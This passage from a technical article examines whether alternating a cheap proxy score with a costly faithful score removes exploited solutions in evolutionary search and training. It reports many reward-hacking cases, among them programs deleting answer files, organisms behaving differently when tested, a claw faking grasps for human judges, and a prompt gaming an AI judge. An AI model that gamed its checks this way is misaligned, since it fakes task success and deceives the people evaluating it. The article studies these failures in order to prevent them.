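# Alternating a cheap proxy objective with an expensive faithful one: does it remove exploited solutions, and at what cost?

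## Cheap proxies, faithful objectives and exploited solutions

Many design problems have a score that engineers trust but cannot practically use often. Engineers can test a walking robot on a real floor or a circuit on a bench, and an expert can judge a piece of text, but a computer search may need a hundred thousand scores, too many to obtain this way. Most searches therefore use a faster proxy, such as a simulation or a short list of tests. An alternating schedule uses the proxy for most of the scoring and the trusted score at set times to correct the result. Researchers in evolutionary computation have long used such schedules to save time, but in the older literature they seldom examined whether the schedules also remove candidates that score well only because of a flaw in the proxy.

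### Evolutionary algorithms in outline

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population, a set of candidate solutions usually generated at random. A fitness function gives each candidate a number, its fitness. Selection picks parents, favouring the fitter candidates, and variation makes offspring from them, either by copying a parent with small random changes or by combining parts of two parents. The offspring replace weaker candidates, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is called a generation.

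Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, give the example of evolving a legged robot to walk, with fitness measured as the distance it travels before it falls. The controllers that travel farthest become parents, in the hope that their offspring will travel farther. Because selection depends only on distance, a controller that travels far without walking also becomes a parent.

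Reinforcement learning trains a single policy, a neural network that chooses actions or text. The training procedure lets the policy act, scores the outcome with a reward, and adjusts the network to make high-reward behaviour more likely.

Both methods need many scores. Running a population of 200 for 500 generations requires 100,000 fitness evaluations. On one machine, these take a little over a day at one second each and almost two years at ten minutes each.

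### Proxy, faithful objective, exploit

The proxy objective p(x) is a cheap score for a candidate x that stands in for what the designer wants. The faithful objective f(x) costs more to evaluate and tracks what the designer wants more closely, though not perfectly. If one proxy evaluation costs c_p and one faithful evaluation costs c_f, the cost ratio is c_p/c_f, which is 0.01 for a proxy a hundred times cheaper.

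An exploited solution, or exploit, is a candidate whose p(x) is high because of a flaw in the proxy and whose f(x) is low. An honest solution gets its p(x) by doing the intended task. A false optimum is a point that is best by p but not by f. It isn't necessarily an exploit, since it could be the second-best design by f.

People usually use a proxy because the true objective takes too many resources to measure, and this problem is older than computers. Biologists who breed proteins in the laboratory often cannot select for exactly the property they want without a lot of work, so they select for something easier to measure. Lehman and colleagues cite the first rule of this kind of breeding, "you get what you select for". Sometimes, though, the true goal is easy to check but does not guide the search. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe the dungeon game NetHack,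 which a player wins by carrying an amulet back to the surface. A program can detect a win at once, but learning agents win so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for winning alone. Researchers rewarded the game score instead, and many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters.

"Faithful" is also a relative term. Many designs use human judgement as the faithful objective, but it can be exploited too. In another case that Dharna and colleagues collect, people watched a simulated robot claw on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. Training produced a policy that placed the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to grasp the object.

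### The empty list and the jumping creatures

GenProg is an evolutionary system that repairs faulty C programs. Its fitness function runs a set of test cases on each variant of the program, and a variant that passes them all counts as a repair. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, who developed GenProg, describe the tests as proxies for a specification of correct behaviour in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025). They add that tests are partial by nature, because one can always construct a program that passes them but fails the full specification, which nobody wrote down.

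Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. The repair's proxy score p was perfect, but its faithful score f was about as low as it could be, and lower than that of the original program, which sorted some lists.

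*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a set of lecture slides by one of GenProg's developers, lists further cases from that system. A web server had a security hole in the function that accepts data from users. None of the server's five tests covered legitimate use of that function, and GenProg removed the function. In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file and printed nothing. Lehman and colleagues add that, with the file gone, the proxy test gave perfect marks to the rest of the population too.

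In the second case, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first defined fitness as the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced reasonable results, with creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally a run produced a tall, motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then redefined fitness as the greatest distance between the ground and the block that started lowest, so that a motionless tower got no credit for its height.

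Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before, and they too were extremely tall. Krcah watched them move and saw that each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, toppled head first and somersaulted. This swung the foot, which had been the lowest block, high into the air and earned an excellent score without a jump.

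These accounts are first-hand anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues selected them from 90 submissions and give no rate at which exploits arise. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, supply some counts from current practice, in which a language model varies programs by editing them. They re-examined 600 logged runs on five tasks and found that three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. On a task that required scheduling 300 transactions, the winning program scored about five times the baseline by placing only three. When the researchers credited only programs that placed all 300, the best search method's advantage over independently sampled programs fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

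The same runs show that selection can spread an exploit once it appears. In the worst run on that task, the 69 top-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) warn in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents in this way, making the search that follows close to worthless.

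### Telling exploitation from ordinary error

A proxy p and a faithful objective f can disagree for reasons other than exploitation. Suppose they share a scale, and call p(x) − f(x) the gap. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the gap this way for a system's average output and suggests also reporting how much it has grown since optimisation began. The growth is more informative, because a constant gap can be harmless. A proxy that gives every candidate ten extra points always has a gap of ten, but it ranks the candidates exactly as f does, so selecting on it does no harm. Exploitation typically widens the gap as selection on p continues, because each generation contains more candidates that score well because of a flaw in p.

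Random noise complicates this test. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which the proxy equals the faithful score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selection on the proxy is then partly selection for luck. If a candidate's proxy score lies d points above average, its expected faithful score lies above average by

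d × Var(f) / (Var(f) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, a candidate 2 points up on p is on average 1 point up on f, and a candidate 4 points up on p is on average 2 points up on f. The gap between p and f doubles from 1 point to 2 without any exploit. But f still rises, as it must in this model, and rescoring the same candidates with fresh noise would close the gap on average.

Scoring a solution again with the same simulator does not expose an exploit. Oved and colleagues examined one task that asks for a cheap plan to broadcast data across a network. The simulator took the link prices from data that the candidate program submitted. Some programs submitted wrong data, so the simulator calculated a fraction of their plans' true cost. Rerunning these programs gave the same low cost every time, and only a comparison with the real network exposed the error.

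Ordinary approximation error is also repeatable, so scoring a candidate again cannot distinguish it from exploitation, but the size of the error matters. If p is never wrong by more than e, in either direction, for any candidate the search can reach, then the gap can never exceed e, and the candidate with the best p falls at most 2e short of the best possible f. At worst, the proxy overrates the winner by e and underrates the truly best candidate by e. A coarse simulation that is always within two per cent of the truth will produce false optima, but they will do little harm. A serious exploit requires a large error somewhere the search can reach.

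Such places can be very rare and still decide the outcome, because selection favours extreme scores. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. When the discrepancy is normally distributed, the law holds only very weakly. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, large discrepancies are common enough that the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the range between these extremes, from a regime where harder optimisation still helps, through one where it is useless, to one where it lowers the expected value of the goal. A fall in f therefore shows that selection on p has become harmful, but someone has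 to look at the candidates to learn whether one identifiable trick is behind it.

Overfitting to a few test cases is the problem most similar to exploitation. Program-repair researchers use "overfitting" for any repair that passes the tests but fails to generalise, and they look for it with held-out tests, which the search never uses. Adding more cases of the same kind usually distinguishes overfitting to a few cases from exploitation. A program that has only fitted five particular lists starts to fail when the tests include a sixth. A program that returns the empty list would pass any number of such tests, because none of them compares the output with the input.

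The gap test can still miss exploitation. Wahi points out that an exploit may be present from the first generation, in which case the gap starts wide and need not grow. Exploitation also need not lower f. Wahi reports that an automatic change to a language model's instructions raised its pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary the judge favoured, while the model's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, did not change. A sound diagnosis therefore requires measuring both f and the gap at several points in the run. Few of the engineering studies on approximate fitness report both, and the error they report for a surrogate (a proxy fitted to past faithful evaluations) may or may not include exploitation.

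### Repairing the proxy instead

Krcah changed the fitness measure in response to the towers. When the web server was crippled, Weimer added a sixth test, which led to a good repair. According to Lehman and colleagues, new fitness functions or bans on certain behaviour eventually worked in every case with GenProg. Weimer then recommended vetting each test in advance by asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it.

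All of these changes repair the proxy instead of scheduling a second objective alongside it. The search still runs on one objective that takes little compute, but improving that objective requires the designer's attention. Repair is plainly the right remedy for the sorting program, because testing that the output contains the same numbers as the input takes about as little compute as testing that they are in order, so neither test has to be used sparingly.

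Repairing an objective works less well when its flaws are many or hard to foresee, because each repair fixes only an exploit that somebody has noticed. Krcah's second measure ruled out the tower but still allowed the somersault. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the algorithm placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched their energy model, but the next run produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Dharna and colleagues report a similar case in the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers of a benchmark rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, and the agents let the enemies' shields regenerate to damage them again. After the designers closed that loophole, training led to behaviour that broke the simulator.

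A schedule leaves the proxy's flaw in place and relies on the faithful objective to remove solutions that exploit it, so the designer doesn't have to understand the exploit or even know that it exists. However, the faithful objective must be able to score candidates during the run, and the search will spend most of its time under a proxy that still rewards the wrong thing. Whether the schedule is worthwhile depends on whether a later faithful phase removes exploited solutions, given that the population may by then contain little else. It also depends on whether the schedule uses fewer resources than the faithful objective would throughout, once the faithful evaluations spent undoing the proxy's effects are counted.

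## The forms a schedule can take

A schedule determines which candidates receive a faithful score and how that score affects the next generation. The common arrangements are a single switch late in the run, alternation between whole generations, a split within each generation, and screening. Exploited solutions can survive at a different point in each arrangement. Electronic circuits are a convenient example for comparing them because the proxy and the faithful objective can be two settings of the same simulator.

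### A gate that passes only the short test

A NAND gate is a logic circuit with two inputs whose output is low only when both inputs are high. An evolutionary algorithm can design one by varying the connections between a few transistors and scoring each candidate with SPICE, a standard program that calculates how the voltages in a circuit change over time.

In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (2004), Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues show an evolved gate that worked as a NAND gate in a ten-microsecond simulation but gave the wrong output in a 100-second simulation with much slower inputs. They had evolved several circuits that worked only if the inputs switched faster than stored charge could drain away. For a few microseconds, a point in such a circuit can stay at the right voltage without any transistor holding it there.

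With the short simulation as p and the long one as f, this gate is an exploit. SPICE accurately predicted both the correct output and the wrong one. The flaw was the choice of a ten-microsecond test, and a hundred more tests of that length would not have exposed it. Human designers assume that a logic gate should also work with slow signals, but nobody had written that assumption into the fitness function.

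The long test takes more computation because SPICE advances in small time steps. At a fixed step size, 100 seconds takes ten million times as many steps as ten microseconds. Larger steps would make the long simulation practical but could not show whether the gate responds quickly. Stoica and colleagues found that evolving circuits only on slow tests produced slow gates, so a faithful objective has to cover both timescales. They suggest a single simulation long enough to expose the draining charge, with steps small enough to measure speed. They don't report how often such gates arise.

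### One switch, late in the run

In the pseudocode below, `breed(pop)` selects parents by their current scores and returns the next generation, which may include unchanged copies of the best candidates. A staged schedule has a proxy phase of S generations and then a faithful phase of F generations.

```
pop = random candidates
repeat S times:
    score every x in pop by p(x)
    pop = breed(pop)
repeat F times:
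    score every x in pop by f(x)
    pop = breed(pop)
return the x in pop with the highest f(x)
```

Ignoring the scores needed for the last line, the faithful fraction is F/(S + F). If the gate designers ran 300 generations on the short simulation and 100 on the long one, it would be a quarter. At the switch, a gate that depends on stored charge would drop from the top of the ranking to near the bottom. Breeding then continues under f, so if a mutation adds the missing connection, the repaired gate scores high and leaves offspring. Researchers who evolve robot controllers in simulation and finish on the physical robot use this form.

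Selection on p alone produces the population at the switch. If every gate in that population relies on stored charge, the faithful phase has to start from those gates.

### Whole generations in turn

An alternating schedule returns to the proxy after each faithful phase. The simplest version repeats a fixed cycle of *a* generations on the proxy and *b* generations on the faithful objective.

```
pop = random candidates
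repeat until the budget runs out:
    repeat a times:
        score every x in pop by p(x)
        pop = breed(pop)
    repeat b times:
        score every x in pop by f(x)
        pop = breed(pop)
return the x in pop with the highest f(x)
```

If a schedule runs *a* proxy generations followed by *b* faithful ones, the faithful fraction is *b*/(*a* + *b*), or 10% for nine proxy generations followed by one faithful generation. Some schedules adjust *a* and *b* during the run according to how much the two objectives diverge.

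In an alternating schedule, the faithful phases start earlier than in a staged one, so exploits have less time to displace other solutions. But each return to the proxy rewards exploits again. A charge-dependent gate can then spread from one or two copies that survived the faithful phase, or from a new mutation.

That danger changes if the proxy is updated during the run. In Singh, Brownlee and Cairns (2022), *Towards Explainable Metaheuristic*, the algorithm alternates at regular intervals between the true fitness function and a surrogate. After each round of true evaluations, it refits the surrogate to the current population and all earlier ones. Refitting can correct the surrogate where it overrated a region, whereas the ten-microsecond simulation is fixed and keeps its errors. Singh and colleagues used the surrogate to identify which variables matter in a good solution, and did not measure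 whether refitting removed exploits.

Either schedule can fail if the program reuses stored scores after a switch. Many evolutionary algorithms carry their best candidates forward unchanged and keep their scores to save time. If the program does not rescore those candidates when it switches to the faithful objective, an exploit keeps its proxy score and may outrank every legitimate solution. Both pieces of pseudocode avoid this by scoring every candidate in every generation.

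### Screening

Screening keeps an archive of candidates with faithful scores and uses the proxy only to decide which of their offspring to test.

```
archive = some candidates, each scored by f(x)
repeat until the budget runs out:
    new = many offspring of archive members
    tested = the k members of new with the highest p(x)
    score every x in tested by f(x)
    archive = the best of archive and tested, by f(x)
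return the x in archive with the highest f(x)
```

Suppose each round produces 100 new gates, scores them all on the short simulation and then runs the long one on the top five. The faithful fraction is 5/105, or about 4.8%. A charge-dependent gate may well reach the top five, but its low f then keeps it out of the archive unless the archive's members are just as bad. A gate kept out of the archive leaves no offspring, so exploits cannot build up over many generations as they can in a proxy phase.

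Charge-dependent gates can still waste the budget. If mutation produces them often enough, they may take all five places round after round, and the archive stops improving. Gates that don't depend on charge but score too low in the short simulation never get a long test.

### Splitting each generation

The last form applies both objectives in the same generation. It scores each candidate on the faithful objective with probability q and on the proxy otherwise.

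```
pop = random candidates
repeat until the budget runs out:
    for every x in pop:
        with probability q, score x by f(x)
        otherwise, score x by p(x)
    pop = breed(pop)
return the x in pop with the highest f(x)
```

The faithful fraction is q on average. This form requires p and f to share a scale, because selection compares candidates scored by one with candidates scored by the other. If p scores are generally higher, the candidates that happen to be scored by p have an unearned advantage.

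Circuit designers call this "mixtrinsic" evolution. Extrinsic evolution scores circuits in software, and intrinsic evolution scores them on a reconfigurable chip, where electronic switches connect the transistors in different ways. Stoica, in *Toward Evolvable Hardware Chips*, had used both methods to search for a circuit with a bell-shaped response. Except for a known human design that the search rediscovered, the few circuits he tested failed when moved from simulation to the chip or from the chip to simulation.

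Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000), in *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, proposed scoring some of the circuits in each run in software and others in hardware. They tested the idea on an AND gate, whose output should be high only when both inputs are high. Every run had 30 candidates and 30 generations. They made about 20 runs in software alone and about 20 in hardware alone. They describe the best two circuits from the final generation of a software run. One worked on the chip. The other failed there, although it had scored higher in simulation because the fitness function rewarded a higher voltage for a logical 1. A circuit evolved on the chip failed in simulation.

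They then did five runs, assigning each candidate to software or hardware with equal probability. The best six circuits of the last generation gave similar responses on both. This fits the idea that mixing removes circuits that depend on one platform, but the evidence is weak. The paper gives no failure rate for the 40 or so unmixed runs, and the top six circuits in one population are often close relatives, so they hardly count as six independent successes. The paper also doesn't establish why the simulated circuit failed. The simulator's model may have had a flaw that selection exploited, or the measurement on the chip may have been wrong.

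These experiments also do not pair a cheap proxy with an expensive faithful objective. Stoica and colleagues assume that hardware is the faster test and suggest sending more candidates to it to save time. In the conference tutorial *Evolvable Hardware for Autonomous Systems*, Stoica (2005) says that evolution on the laboratory's chips runs at more than ten thousand times the speed of SPICE on a desktop computer. One run tested 8,200 circuits in about eight seconds.

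Faster tests are less faithful. Charge left by one circuit can affect the next circuit's score, and a quick test may measure a circuit before it has settled. On the earlier chip, the output began to weaken when the test signal exceeded 1 kHz, so Stoica concluded that the chip could not reliably test more than 1,000 circuits per second. The designers combined two imperfect tests because they wanted circuits that worked on the chip and that engineers could also analyse in software. Their results therefore help show whether mixing two tests makes them agree, but offer little evidence on whether a few faithful scores can correct many proxy scores.

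The 2004 paper by Stoica and colleagues extends the method to that more usual case, scoring most circuits on a simplified transistor model and the rest on the manufacturer's full model. It also makes the general claim that mixing the two tests would, over the generations, eliminate solutions that do poorly on either one.

A simple calculation shows when this holds. Suppose that an exploit leaves m copies in the next generation when p scores it and none when f does. Its expected number of copies is

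(1 − q) × m,

which exceeds one whenever m is greater than 1/(1 − q). With q at one half, an exploit that leaves three copies after a proxy score still multiplies by 1.5 per generation on average, even though the faithful test removes half of its copies each time. An honest circuit that scores equally well on both tests leaves m copies every time, so the exploit's numbers halve relative to it in each generation. Mixing therefore eliminates exploits fairly quickly if the population contains an honest circuit that scores about as well. Early in a search it may not contain one, and the exploit can then spread.

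### Three arrangements that are not schedules

A weighted sum scores every candidate on both objectives and adds the results, for example as (1 − w) × p(x) + w × f(x). *Mixtrinsic Evolution* includes one such variant, called "combined", which averages each circuit's software and hardware scores. Five runs of it also produced a gate that worked on both. But a weighted sum requires a faithful evaluation of every candidate as well as a proxy evaluation, so it takes more work than using f alone.

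A weighted sum also allows a high score on the proxy p to make up for a low score on the faithful objective f. Suppose an exploit scores 1.0 on p and 0.2 on f, while an honest circuit scores 0.55 on both. The equal-weight average is 0.6 for the exploit and 0.55 for the honest circuit, so the exploit ranks first in every generation. A staged schedule would rank the honest circuit first as soon as it switched to f. The split form lies between the two. A candidate's expected score is still a weighted sum, with q as the weight on f, but each candidate needs only one evaluation per generation.

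Stoica and colleagues also tried to widen the disagreement between the scores by rewarding circuits for a high ratio of hardware fitness to software fitness. Preliminary runs produced circuits that worked on the chip and failed in simulation. Evidently, the search could easily find circuits that depend on effects missing from the simulator.

A curriculum changes the task. Stoica's tutorial describes evolving a circuit that converts 2-bit numbers into voltages, then using it as a building block for a 3-bit converter, and that in turn for a 4-bit one. Each stage is harder than the last, but a working 2-bit converter correctly solves the 2-bit task, and the later stages build on it. A schedule instead keeps the task the same and changes how accurately the score measures success. The same tutorial describes a two-stage search for a multiplier circuit, which uses 200 generations to find the connections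 between transistors and 40 to choose the transistors' sizes. Like a staged schedule, that search switches once, but the switch changes which features of the circuit can vary, so it gives no protection against a flaw in the score.

A final check applies f only after the search has finished, which is the case where F is zero in the staged pseudocode. It can reject the winner or pick a better candidate from the last population, but no new candidates are bred afterwards. If every gate in that population depends on stored charge, the designers learn that the run failed and have to start another.

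### The fabricated NAND/NOR gate

The best-known success in the 2004 paper relied on a final check. Stoica and colleagues evolved a six-transistor circuit that acts as either a NAND gate or a NOR gate, whose output is high only when both inputs are low. The supply voltage, 1.8 or 3.3 volts, determines which gate it acts as. They had the circuit made as a custom chip, and its measured behaviour agreed well with the simulations. According to the paper, this was the first fabricated chip with a circuit layout designed by evolution.

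The whole search used the simplified transistor model. Most of the team's experiments had populations of 40 and ran for 400 generations, or 16,000 evaluations each. The final circuit passed when the team simulated it with the manufacturer's full model. It also passed at supply voltages 10% above and below nominal, and at −20 and 200 °C. The paper describes mixed evaluation as a way to speed up such searches and make the results more robust, but reports that this run did not use it.

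The chip therefore provides no evidence that alternation works, though it does show that the simplified model was accurate enough for this gate. The team reports the same for its logic gates in general, but expects the model to be inadequate for designs that push the limits of performance, such as those running at very high frequencies.

The team had also repaired the proxy in advance. An earlier OR gate had passed a test of the four input combinations in one fixed order but was very slow when the inputs changed in other orders, so the new fitness function included every input change that should alter the output. An earlier AND gate had produced a degraded output when connected to a copy of itself, so the team allowed inputs to connect only to the transistors' control terminals, which prevents this. The team also extended each simulation to 1.5 seconds, long enough to exclude gates that depend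 on stored charge. These repairs probably account for much of the success, though the paper reports no run without them.

Other circuits did less well in their final checks. Most of those the team evolved only under normal operating conditions still worked when it varied the supply voltage and temperature, but some failed. When a circuit fails a check made only at the end, the team has to run another search. A schedule would have applied the wider tests while the population could still change in response.

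| Form | What enters the next generation | Where an exploit can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One late switch | Offspring of the best candidates by p before the switch, and by f after it | Anywhere in the population until the switch; afterwards, in flaws of f or in old proxy scores that the program did not recompute |
| Alternating generations | Offspring of the best candidates by whichever objective is in use | In a few copies that survive the faithful phase and spread again under the proxy |
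| Split generation | Offspring of the best candidates in a ranking that mixes p and f scores | Among the copies that received a proxy score in that generation |
| Screening | Only candidates with a high enough f | Among the offspring chosen for testing, where it uses up faithful evaluations but cannot breed |

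## When a faithful phase removes an exploited solution, and when it cannot

Switching a population to the faithful objective f changes which candidates reproduce and leaves everything else as it was. For exploits to disappear as a result, four premises have to hold:

1. The faithful objective scores the exploit below honest solutions.
2. An honest solution survives until the switch, or variation can produce one from the candidates that remain.
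3. The faithful phase lasts long enough for honest solutions to displace the exploits.
4. The next proxy phase does not bring the exploits back.

A staged schedule needs only the first three premises, because it never returns to the proxy p. Researchers who found exploits mostly repaired the fitness function rather than scheduling a second one, so much of the evidence on these premises comes from related experiments, such as those in which safeguards failed or researchers moved populations from one environment to another.

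### Exploits that pass the faithful test

The first premise is easiest to meet when the proxy is a coarser version of the faithful objective. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by taking larger time steps when a body had fewer cells. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution then produced bodies of only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank through the floor between steps. The simulator corrected each overlap by pushing the cells up, and the repeated pushes made the robot vibrate across the ground. A simulation with small steps would detect contact at the surface and not apply this force, so it would probably score these robots below any that could really crawl. Cheney's group instead repaired the simulator by raising the minimum body size, adding damping at the ground and changing the rule for the time step.

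Charles Ofria's case is harder, because his exploits passed a check designed to remove them. He worked with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete for limited resources. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations separately, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Rates held steady at first, then began to climb.

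The ordinary environment worked like a proxy phase, since it rewarded the fast replication that Ofria wanted to exclude, and the isolated test served as the faithful objective. But the test always supplied the same inputs, so mutants that stopped replicating on those inputs passed and then replicated quickly in the ordinary environment. Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the ordinary ones. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing.

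Repeating the random test would have limited this trick but not ended it. An organism that performs the tasks with probability s passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − s)^n. With ten tests, an organism that performs the tasks half the time passes about once in a thousand attempts. One that performs them a tenth of the time passes in 35% of attempts and keeps roughly a tenth of the advantage.

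Ofria's third attempt, which worked, was to track replication rates along each lineage while the organisms were reproducing and remove any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This measured the unwanted behaviour where it occurred, so organisms no longer gained by behaving differently in a separate test. The first premise can therefore fail even when f measures accurately, if a candidate's behaviour depends on which objective is scoring it. This can happen with a program if anything in its input differs between the two evaluations, but not with a fixed shape.

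A candidate may also alter the test, as one GenProg variant did by deleting the file of correct answers. If that file had belonged to the faithful objective, working and broken programs would all have scored perfectly, and selection could not have separated them, however long the faithful phase lasted. The researchers noticed the problem because many programs suddenly scored perfectly, and when they read those programs, they found them still broken. Anyone alternating the objectives has to protect both from such tampering, for instance by restoring the test files before each evaluation and denying candidates write access to them.

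William Punch's search for low-energy carbon structures illustrates a different difficulty, that f can also be flawed. The physicists' patch ruled out atoms stacked at a single point but left another loophole. If they had kept the original energy model as p and used the patched one as f, a faithful phase would have removed the stacked atoms, as the first premise requires, and then produced the second kind of exploit.

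At the switch, f needs to be right only about the candidates in the population, but once selection acts on f, it needs to be right about everything the search can reach from there. A long faithful phase helps with the third premise but gives the search more time to find flaws in f, and Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often simpler to evolve than the intended solution. The physicists tried only one patch, so we can't tell from the carbon case whether a few more would have been enough.

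The faithful objective can also score every candidate correctly and still give selection no differences to act on. Marc Schoenauer's group searched for arrangements of underground rock that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions. Evolution found arrangements that scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert judged that nobody with any experience of seismic data could take them for solutions. If that expert had scored a whole generation of such arrangements, all of them would have received the same low mark, and none would have had an advantage in reproducing. The first premise compares exploits with honest solutions, so it does not help when the population has no honest solutions.

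### A model with two types

A simple model helps with the other three premises. It is only an illustration, since real populations contain many types and selection varies during a run. Suppose that a population contains one kind of exploit and one kind of honest solution, and let r be the odds of exploit to honest, meaning the number of exploits divided by the number of honest solutions. Each proxy generation multiplies r by a, which is greater than 1. Each faithful generation multiplies r by b, which is less than 1 if the first premise holds. After m proxy generations and k faithful ones, the odds are

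r × a^m × b^k.

If a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, four proxy generations multiply the exploit's odds relative to the honest type by 2.07 and one faithful generation halves them, for a total factor of 1.04, so the exploit still spreads. A second faithful generation lowers the factor to 0.52. With nine proxy generations and one faithful one, the factor is 2.58, and bringing it below 1 takes three faithful generations in total.

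Taking logarithms gives the general condition for the exploit to lose ground over a cycle:

k/m > ln(a) / ln(1/b).

With these values the right-hand side is 0.26, so at least 21% of generations have to be faithful. Researchers don't know a and b before a run, so they have to find a workable share of faithful evaluations by experiment.

The order of the generations doesn't affect the formula's result, so forty proxy generations followed by twenty faithful ones give the same product as ten cycles of four proxy generations and two faithful ones. But the formula can predict a fraction of an honest solution, such as a hundredth, whereas a real population has no honest solutions left once the predicted number falls below one.

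### Losing the last honest solution

Start with 50 exploits and 50 honest solutions, and keep a at 1.2. After t proxy generations, the expected number of honest solutions is

100 / (1 + 1.2^t),

which reaches about one after 25 generations and falls below one in the next. After that, only variation can restore the honest type. A larger population helps surprisingly little. With 1,000 candidates the number falls below one after about 38 generations, and each further tenfold increase adds only about 13 more. An exploit that starts as a single copy among 100 first needs about 25 generations to reach equal shares, so the designer has roughly 50 generations from its first appearance, a date that the designer usually doesn't know.

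Chance can shorten this time. When exploits make up nearly the whole population, a lone honest solution leaves 0.83 copies on average. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that it leaves none is 43%.

Ordinary selection can also be much stronger than a = 1.2. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) used a population of 50 circuits and a common selection rule based only on rank. The expected number of offspring fell linearly from about two for the fittest circuit to about zero for the least fit. If every exploit outranks every honest solution under such a rule, the honest share of the population in each generation is the square of its share in the previous one. A share of 1/2 falls to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256, so a population of 50 that starts half honest would lose all its honest solutions in three generations.

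The rule ignores the size of the scores, so a flaw in p that puts exploits slightly ahead does as much damage as one that puts them far ahead, if the ranking is the same. Thompson's experiment had no such pair of types. In practice, the ranks of exploits and honest solutions would usually overlap, which slows the loss.

Once the honest type has died out, the wait for a new one depends on how many changes separate it from the exploit. If one in 10,000 offspring of exploits is honest, a population of 100 produces one about every 100 generations, so a faithful phase of ten generations has about a 10% chance of producing any. Some exploits, such as a logic gate that lacks one connection, are probably close to an honest design. Krcah's somersaulting towers seem many changes away from a creature that can jump. A single neural network in training has no honest minority, so removing the exploit depends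 on whether training can change that network back.

*The Hierarchical Fair Competition (HFC) Framework for Sustainable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hu, Goodman and colleagues) explains why raising the mutation rate or adding random newcomers seldom recovers the lost type. As the average fitness of a population rises, only newcomers that already score well survive. A candidate from an unexplored region usually scores badly until several generations have refined it, and it rarely lasts that long. Strongly mutating a highly evolved candidate nearly always makes it worse, because its parts have adapted to one another.

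That explanation assumes the objective stays the same. When the search switches to f, the exploits' scores drop sharply, so a new candidate competes against lower scores than it would have a generation earlier. Random candidates should therefore be more useful at the start of a faithful phase than during a proxy phase, at least when the exploits score about as badly on f as random candidates do. Hu and colleagues did not test this.

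Their own remedy divides the population into levels by fitness. New random candidates enter at the bottom and move up as their scores improve, so each competes only with others that are about as good. On a hard benchmark with solutions 256 bits long, this method succeeded reliably with 100 candidates, while a standard algorithm with a common method for preserving diversity was unreliable even with 4,000. The study measured premature convergence and did not test for exploits. Still, in a proxy phase the lower levels could protect solutions that don't exploit the proxy from competing with higher-scoring ones that do, so that they remain in the population when the faithful phase begins.

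Variation also needs a score that rewards partial progress. Thompson's first attempts failed with a fitness function that recorded only whether a circuit's output voltage was above or below the threshold for a logical 1. He then measured average voltages, so that very small improvements counted. None of the 50 random circuits in his successful run could do the task, and the best scored above zero only because of noise. A faithful pass/fail objective may reject every exploit but still not guide the search to an honest solution.

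### How long the correction takes

Suppose a few honest solutions do survive. In the model, 25 proxy generations starting from equal shares raise the odds to about 95 exploits for each honest solution. With b = 0.5, seven faithful generations bring the two types back to roughly equal numbers, and 14 reduce the exploits to less than one in a population of 100. With 14, faithful generations make up 36% of the whole run, compared with the 21% that keeps the odds from rising over a cycle.

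A staged schedule can manage with less if only the final answer matters. Its last step picks the candidate with the highest f, so one surviving candidate that doesn't exploit the proxy is enough. But that candidate competed poorly during the proxy phase and left few descendants, so it may be mediocre. The remaining faithful generations then have to improve it as well as multiply it.

Populations can recover much more slowly than the model suggests. In *Evolution of evolvability and phenotypic plasticity in virtual cells*, simulated cells had to keep their internal resources stable while researchers switched them between a native environment and a new one every 1,000 generations. Over 14,000 generations, 52% of the populations in one set of runs and 75% in another failed at least once to regain a fitness of 0.85 before the next switch. Populations that had readapted after one switch did so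 again after the next in 93% of cases, compared with 55% for populations that had just failed.

These failures were not exploits, because neither environment was a flawed proxy for the other, but they are evidence against assuming that a population will recover just because its ancestors did well under the same conditions. The gap between 93% and 55% might mean that a failure damages a population's ability to adapt, or that some populations were worse at adapting throughout. The first explanation would be more worrying for an alternating schedule, because a faithful phase that ended too soon would make the next one less likely to succeed.

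### Exploits that come back

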